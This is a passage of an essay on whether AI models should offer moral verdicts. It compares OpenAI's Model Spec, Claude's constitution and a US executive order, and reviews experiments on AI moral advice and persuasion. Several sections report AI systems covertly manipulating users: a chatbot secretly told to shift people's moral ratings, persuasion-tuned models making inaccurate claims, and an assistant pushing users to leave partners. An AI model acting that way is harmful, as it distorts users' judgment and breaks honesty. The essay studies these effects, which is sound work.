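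Objectivity is still one of the firmer defaults. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what someone wants to hear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that matters such as tone can adapt to hints from the user, but a change in factual stance should follow an explicit instruction so that everyone can see it happening. OpenAI also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and said it aims to optimize answers for users' benefit, not revenue.

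The same post says that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and would break the rules by dwelling on the need to justify the business ethically. By the same logic, it should give the man his gaming schedule without asking whether he will be proud of his life.

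OpenAI does allow firm moral answers in some cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025) notes that the February 2025 version was not entirely neutral between viewpoints. It barred models from praising violent extremism, demeaning people because of their race or religion, or encouraging self-harm. *ChatGPT станет другим*, a report on the same version by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, says that models were also to hold clear moral positions on misinformation and causing harm.

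A milder example in that version is closer to the man's question. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the approved answer begins "Absolutely!" It calls the celebration meaningful, then says that how to celebrate is a personal choice. This answer makes a value judgment and gives a few reasons for it. Few Americans would object, but some would, so it fits Chan's standard better than Larmore's.

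OpenAI isn't fully neutral about friendship either. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties in October 2025 to the rules that nobody can override in a conversation. The section says that models should support people's connections to the wider world and avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Someone who is happy living in solitude could reasonably disagree with the value behind this rule, though most people share it.

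The company also has its own reasons for neutrality. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. When a model declines to take sides on abortion, the reason may be respect for users or its maker's wish to avoid angering customers, and users can't tell which from the answer. OpenAI did at least publish its goal, while the man's sister never disclosed hers.

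### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026. It allows Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving well-reasoned arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This distinction is close to the one in Noggle's definition of manipulation. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

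Anthropic also asks Claude to be honest about its views even when that is uncomfortable, and treats deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. But it also asks Claude to be wary of actively promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. These instructions are in tension, but both allow Claude to give an opinion, with reasons, to someone who asks for one.

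The constitution treats contested political topics differently. Claude should by default behave like a professional who serves the public, giving balanced information in neutral terms and not volunteering opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks directly, Claude can decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. This is more open than claiming to have no view, although van der Rijt and colleagues would doubt that Claude has a view to acknowledge. This reticence applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, and Claude should still say so when the evidence is clear.

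thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules make it easier for users to tell whether an answer was a mistake. An approach based on character may cope better with questions that nobody wrote a rule for, and many questions about how to live are like this, but users will find it harder to predict which of them get an opinion.

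### The executive order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Free Systems quotes the same sentence from guidance the administration issued later.

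So the order doesn't forbid disclosed judgments. It also lets companies meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), specifications or evaluations. Such documents would do little for someone in the man's position, who could read a hundred pages about a model and still not notice that one answer was slanted. A phrase like "this is a value judgment" in the answer itself would help him much more.

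The order also illustrates Fisher and colleagues' point that defining neutrality involves taking a position. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, a judgment many Americans would call partisan.

It is unclear what counts as prompting a judgment. Free Systems warns that the exception will encourage companies to guess users' politics from their past conversations and quietly tailor answers to match. The post suggests that assistants give a neutral answer first, then offer a menu of perspectives, such as a libertarian or a conservative one. This would prevent covert steering, and it fits OpenAI's rule that a change of perspective should follow an explicit request. The menu would be less useful to the man, because he didn't ask what a libertarian would think of his plan.

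### The inheritance question and the abortion question

None of these documents discusses the man's question, so how each would apply to it is a matter of inference. OpenAI's would probably lead to an answer based on his own aims. Infobae describes an example in which a model compares job offers using a priority that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes this assumption visible and lets him correct it. In the inheritance case, the model might reply:

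> You told me you loved coaching your nephew's team and wanted to do more of it. If that's still true, I don't think this plan fits well, because it fills the hours when the kids are free. Have I got that right?

This answer gives a verdict only on whether the plan serves something he already values. Even Larmore should have little objection to it, since it doesn't rely on a disputed view of the good. Gaus would count it as talking to him. But it doesn't answer his question, which was whether the life would be a good one, and the assistant can't give this answer if he hasn't mentioned any aims. In that case, OpenAI's default of objectivity would probably favour the neutral reply, perhaps with a friendly remark about keeping up with friends.

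Claude's constitution seems to permit the reasoned judgment. The man asked for an opinion, gaming isn't a hot-button political issue, and a deliberately vague answer would conflict with the honesty rule. But the constitution doesn't clearly require a verdict, because Claude is also supposed to be wary of promoting its views. A short verdict with its reasons and main exception would satisfy both instructions.

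The executive order wouldn't apply to the man's assistant unless a federal agency had bought it. Even then, an opinion on his retirement is hardly a partisan judgment, and he prompted the opinion.

If a user asks whether abortion should be legal, an assistant following either company's rules would probably set out the main positions and their best arguments, correct any factual mistakes and give no verdict. The constitution's rule on contested politics implies this fairly directly, and OpenAI's default of objectivity probably implies it too. If the user asked for the strongest case for one side, OpenAI's model should be able to write it, since thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion among the February 2025 rules. The order appears to allow a verdict if the user asks for one, but not one that a developer built in and hid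 from users.

An assistant has good reasons to treat the two questions differently. A law on abortion coerces people, so Larmore's argument applies to it much more directly than to how the man spends his evenings, which nobody will vote on. An assistant that took sides on abortion could also affect elections. In the 2026 evaluation, many people disapproved even of seeing the other side's case, so an assistant that gave a verdict would probably lose the trust of a large group of its users.

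But abortion isn't always a political question. A woman who is eight weeks pregnant might ask whether ending the pregnancy would be wrong. She is asking about her own life, as the man was, and an answer written for a debate about the law could seem cold to her. Her convictions may also be more central to her identity than the man's plan is to his, and a wrong answer could do far more harm. The published rules don't clearly settle her case. An assistant could ask what worries her most and help her reason from what she already believes. For example, if she thinks a fetus gains moral standing gradually, the assistant could explain what that view would mean at eight weeks and where people who hold it disagree. That would give her reasons she can use without telling her what to conclude.

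## How users respond to reasons and to verdicts

The argument for giving reasons assumes that they engage the listener's judgment. Perfectionists hope the man with the inheritance will read that gaming all day would leave little room for friends, and ask himself whether that is true of him. But he might just see the words "a poorer life", feel relieved that someone has settled the question, and drop his plan. The assistant could then have left out the reasons and had the same effect. To find out whether reasons make a difference, psychologists have given some people a recommendation with an argument and others the same recommendation without one.

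### Advice with and without an argument

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report the most direct test in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They ran it in May 2023 on 1,269 people from a US online panel. Participants read about a runaway tram that would kill five people unless someone pushed a stranger off a bridge to stop it. Before judging whether it would be right to push him, they read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The advice recommended either pushing him or not pushing him, and it appeared with or without ChatGPT's argument. The researchers credited it to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor.

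The table shows how many people then thought that pushing the stranger would be right.

| Named source | Argument included | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a large effect, but adding an argument made no statistically significant difference. If anything, ChatGPT's advice had a slightly larger effect without one. If we assume that nobody did the opposite of what they were told out of defiance, about 43% of those who read ChatGPT's arguments would have followed its advice whichever answer it recommended, and the other 57% would have given the same answer regardless.

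On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95) than without one (3.29), but the argument made them no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas distressing, gladly accept any advice that resolves them, and afterwards persuade themselves that the advice made sense.

Each group in the experiment had only about 160 people, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten points. There was no group without advice, but most people in other studies think it wrong to push the stranger, so the advice to push him probably changed many answers. The researchers kept only participants who could remember who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this in advance, but it selects people who paid attention to the verdict, though not necessarily to the argument. In the same team's 2023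 study, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, only 767 of 1,851 participants passed these checks.

### Later experiments

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) came to a similar conclusion using a live language model and more ordinary dilemmas, in which people had to choose between their own interests and someone else's. In one experiment, the model defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, but absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. In another experiment, a model that had just given inappropriate, rambling advice was as persuasive as one that had given good advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and defer to it if it seems good enough.

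When a recommendation persuades people equally well without reasons, they may be thinking of reasons themselves, although this has been taken as a sign of deference. Someone told to help her neighbour can easily think of why she should, so a bare recommendation may start her thinking as well as an argument would. The result for absurd reasons, if it holds up, also suggests that people read the reasons they are given and don't accept just anything.

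Reasons did make a difference in an experiment by Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas like the tram case. One group heard an AI's answers, another heard the answers with a short explanation, a third heard the answers of six actors posing as participants, and a control group heard no answers. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers went against what most people consider right. People conformed more to the AI when it explained its answers, and the difference was large (d = 0.80, a gap of 0.80 standard deviations between the two groups). They conformed to it nearly as much as to the actors.

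The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which a researcher played at the right moments. Its explanations were a sentence or two long and appealed to principles such as double effect, which distinguishes between intending a harm and only foreseeing it. Few people can assess such a principle as quickly as they hear it, so the explanations may have persuaded people mainly by sounding learned. Comparing how much people are persuaded with and without explanations isn't enough to tell whether they weighed the reasons.

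In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants gave their judgment first, and a language model then argued against it. Most kept their original judgment, but about 37% changed their minds about pushing a stranger in front of a tram, and 32% about diverting the tram with a switch. We can't tell from these figures whether the model's arguments or the mere fact of disagreement changed their minds.

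### Persuasion by volume

Reasons seem to matter more when people discuss policy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, about one of 707 political issues. They told the models to persuade people, and measured how far their agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale compared with a control group.

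Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy the researchers tried, including storytelling. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to personal information about the listener, a practice that worries many people, added less than one point.

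This also made the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got only 62% right when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to make many claims runs out of true ones.

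*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human experts. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, even though the debaters included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people who had talked to Claude gave Save the Children 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had talked to professional fundraisers.

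The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

People were also poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (r = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. But the effects faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later.

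The tasks here differ from those in the tram experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Someone who reads about the tram already has all the facts, so an argument can only tell her what to make of them, whereas someone who discusses housing policy may learn things she didn't know. The man's question is somewhere in between. He knows his own life far better than the assistant does, but he may not know how people who stop working early tend to fare. If the pattern carries over, I'd guess that he would respond more to the assistant's facts than to how it weighs them, and that he would have trouble noticing if a fact was wrong, but it would be unsafe to generalize from this guess.

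### When persuasion becomes manipulation

None of this shows manipulation by itself, because good arguments are supposed to change people's minds. Finding that arguments never had any effect would count more against the reason-giving view. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to distort someone's thinking, so evidence of it has to concern how the change came about and what the speaker was trying to do.

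The 2026 experiments leave the first of these open. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little support, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener finds convincing, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The listener is responding to reasons in the first two explanations, but in the third she is responding to the length of the list, and a list of irrelevant claims might have worked as well. A developer that knew the third explanation was correct, and trained its assistant to write long lists for that reason, would be manipulating users even if every item was true.

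One way to look for manipulation is to make the reasons worse and see whether people are still persuaded. If absurd reasons work as well as good ones, the reasons probably aren't engaging anyone's judgment. Being persuaded by a false statistic doesn't show the same thing, because a person can weigh the statistic sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion if she can't tell from the number that it is false. Her reasoning isn't at fault in that case, though the speaker may have been dishonest or careless.

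A chatbot's aims can also determine which way users' moral judgments shift. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative, then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Harsh ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and lenient ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still there two weeks later, while ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed about the same.

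This was manipulation whatever its effect. The chatbot would have argued the opposite if the participant had started on the other side, so it couldn't have been giving its true reasons, which Galston requires. The size of the effect is less certain. The sample was small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, although Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out drift as the explanation. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

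Unlike all these chatbots, the assistant in the inheritance example has not been told to persuade the user. It can mention that playing with friends would weaken its case, which a model instructed to persuade has little reason to do. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what assistants could do to users than of the effect of an honest opinion.

### Verdicts in real conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million real-world conversations that people had with it during one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for distorted value judgments, meaning judgments inauthentic to the person's own values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest talks to an assistant and is unconsciously pressured into thinking that economic needs should come first.

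Transcripts rarely reveal what a user deeply values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They rated this by how far users handed moral judgments over to the AI:

- None: the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment.
- Mild: the user occasionally asks for its opinion but keeps the final say.
- Moderate: the user regularly relies on it to judge right and wrong.
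- Severe: the user systematically outsources moral judgment, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".

On this scale, the neutral reply would probably count as "none" and the reasoned judgment as "mild", only because the man asked for an opinion and got one. The study can't show that verdicts are riskier than neutral replies, because its definitions assume that they are. The levels also depend on how much judgment the user hands over to the AI, regardless of whether the AI gives reasons.

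Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where the man's question would probably belong, had moderate or severe potential for distorted values, beliefs or actions, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

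In many of the worst cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the right, and the AI called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. Users rarely pushed back, partly because of how the researchers chose these conversations: a user who argued with the AI would be less likely to count as handing over her judgment.

The researchers found no cases in the December sample where a value judgment had actually been distorted. But they could only detect distortion if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation, and a user who hadn't noticed her values change wouldn't regret it.

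They also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that a value judgment had actually been distorted, which is unsurprising because regret was often one of the signs. Many people apparently like firm verdicts when they get them. Training an assistant to maximize ratings might therefore make it give such verdicts more often, although a standard model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

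Perfectionists can accept most of this but should question the definition. Sharma and colleagues think that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. Telling someone fifty times to leave her partner may well disempower her. But suppose an argument convinces the man to value friendship more. If only his earlier values count as authentic, nobody could ever improve his values by arguing with him. It seems better to ask whether he would still endorse the change if he knew exactly how it happened.

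### Disclosure, counterarguments and questions

Telling people that advice comes from an AI seems to affect how they feel about it more than whether they follow it. In the tram experiment, people thought ChatGPT had less moral authority than a moral adviser, but its advice didn't influence them significantly less. Landes and colleagues likewise found that people trusted human advisers more than language models but were equally persuaded by both.

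Two other experiments found that people's beliefs about who wrote a piece of moral advice or reasoning had some effect on their attitudes to it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants preferred GPT-4's advice in 47% of dilemmas when they knew its source, and in 53.7% when they didn't. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with moral justifications that they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them. People may rate advice slightly lower when it is labelled as AI-written and otherwise read it in the same way, so neither result shows that a label makes them think harder.

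Warning people about bias may not help much either. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. People can't tell from a general warning which sentence to doubt. But when the assistant tells the man that it would worry much less if he played with friends, he learns what its verdict depends on and can check that part.

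The evidence on counterarguments is less direct. About a third of people changed their minds when a language model argued against their view of the tram case, so an assistant might be able to reduce the influence of its own verdict by adding the best case against it. But people may just go along with whatever they heard last. Researchers could test this by having the same assistant give a verdict and then argue against it, with strong arguments for some people and weak ones for others.

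Asking for the user's own view first might also help, because someone who has already worked out what he thinks can compare a verdict with that. In the counterargument study, people committed to an answer before the model responded, and most stuck to it. In the tram experiment by Krügel and colleagues, the advice came first, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for a proper comparison.

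In the 2026 persuasion experiments, limiting the AI to shorter, slower messages cut its effect on agreement by about 4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. But the shorter messages also contained fewer arguments, and people rated those arguments as weaker, so they may have agreed less without thinking any more critically.

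### If the man would have deferred anyway

If the man accepts the assistant's verdict but would have accepted it without any reasons, the premise that valid reasons engage a listener's judgment looks false in his case. The assistant has done what Galston asks of a speaker, but the man is no safer from a bad verdict than if it had only told him what to do. A neutralist can say that the assistant should therefore have withheld its verdict.

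A perfectionist can reply that respecting someone is different from protecting him. If a surgeon clearly explains the risks of an operation and invites questions, she has respected her patient even if he signs the form without listening. She treated him as someone who could understand the risks and say no. On this reading, the premise means that reasons give a person something to evaluate, whether or not he does so.

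This is correct but incomplete. A surgeon who knows that hardly any of her patients listen should change how she explains things. If she keeps reciting the same speech, she is mainly protecting herself. Developers who know about these experiments are in a similar position. Galston and Wall want speakers to give reasons so that people can use their rational powers, so perfectionists also have reason to care whether people use them.

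Reasons can also protect people in ways that we can't see from a single judgment about a tram. If absurd reasons do put people off, having to give reasons exposes some bad advice that a bare verdict would hide. The man can also show the reply to his sister, who may spot a mistake that he missed. If he finds in six months that his gaming friends are excellent company, he will know which part of the advice was wrong. Giving reasons protects people less well from false facts, which don't look absurd, so the assistant should leave out any factual claim it isn't confident about.

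The neutralist is still right that when people defer, a wrong verdict probably does more harm than a balanced list, and that attaching reasons to it doesn't remove the danger. But the tram experiment didn't include a balanced list, so we can't learn from it how much safer one would be. And a developer that withheld every verdict because it thought users couldn't handle them would be showing the kind of distrust that Galley criticizes. It would be better to give verdicts in a way that makes users defer less automatically.

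The reasoned judgment in the inheritance example opens with its conclusion, which may be the wrong order. The assistant could begin like this:

> What would you miss about working, and who would you see in an ordinary week? If you'd rather just hear my view, I'm happy to give it.

This gets him thinking before he hears a verdict, but he can get the verdict without answering, so the help isn't conditional. The assistant can then give two reasons that bear on what he has said, rather than the dozens of claims a model might make to win the argument. If he immediately replies that he'll go back to work, the assistant can ask which reason persuaded him and remind him that he knows his life better than it does.

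The assistant should ask this only once, because repeated questions would suggest it doubted his ability to decide. If he says he is happy to take its word, it should accept that. People often follow a friend's advice without examining it, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. But as more users reply this way, a developer has to be more careful about which verdicts its assistant gives.
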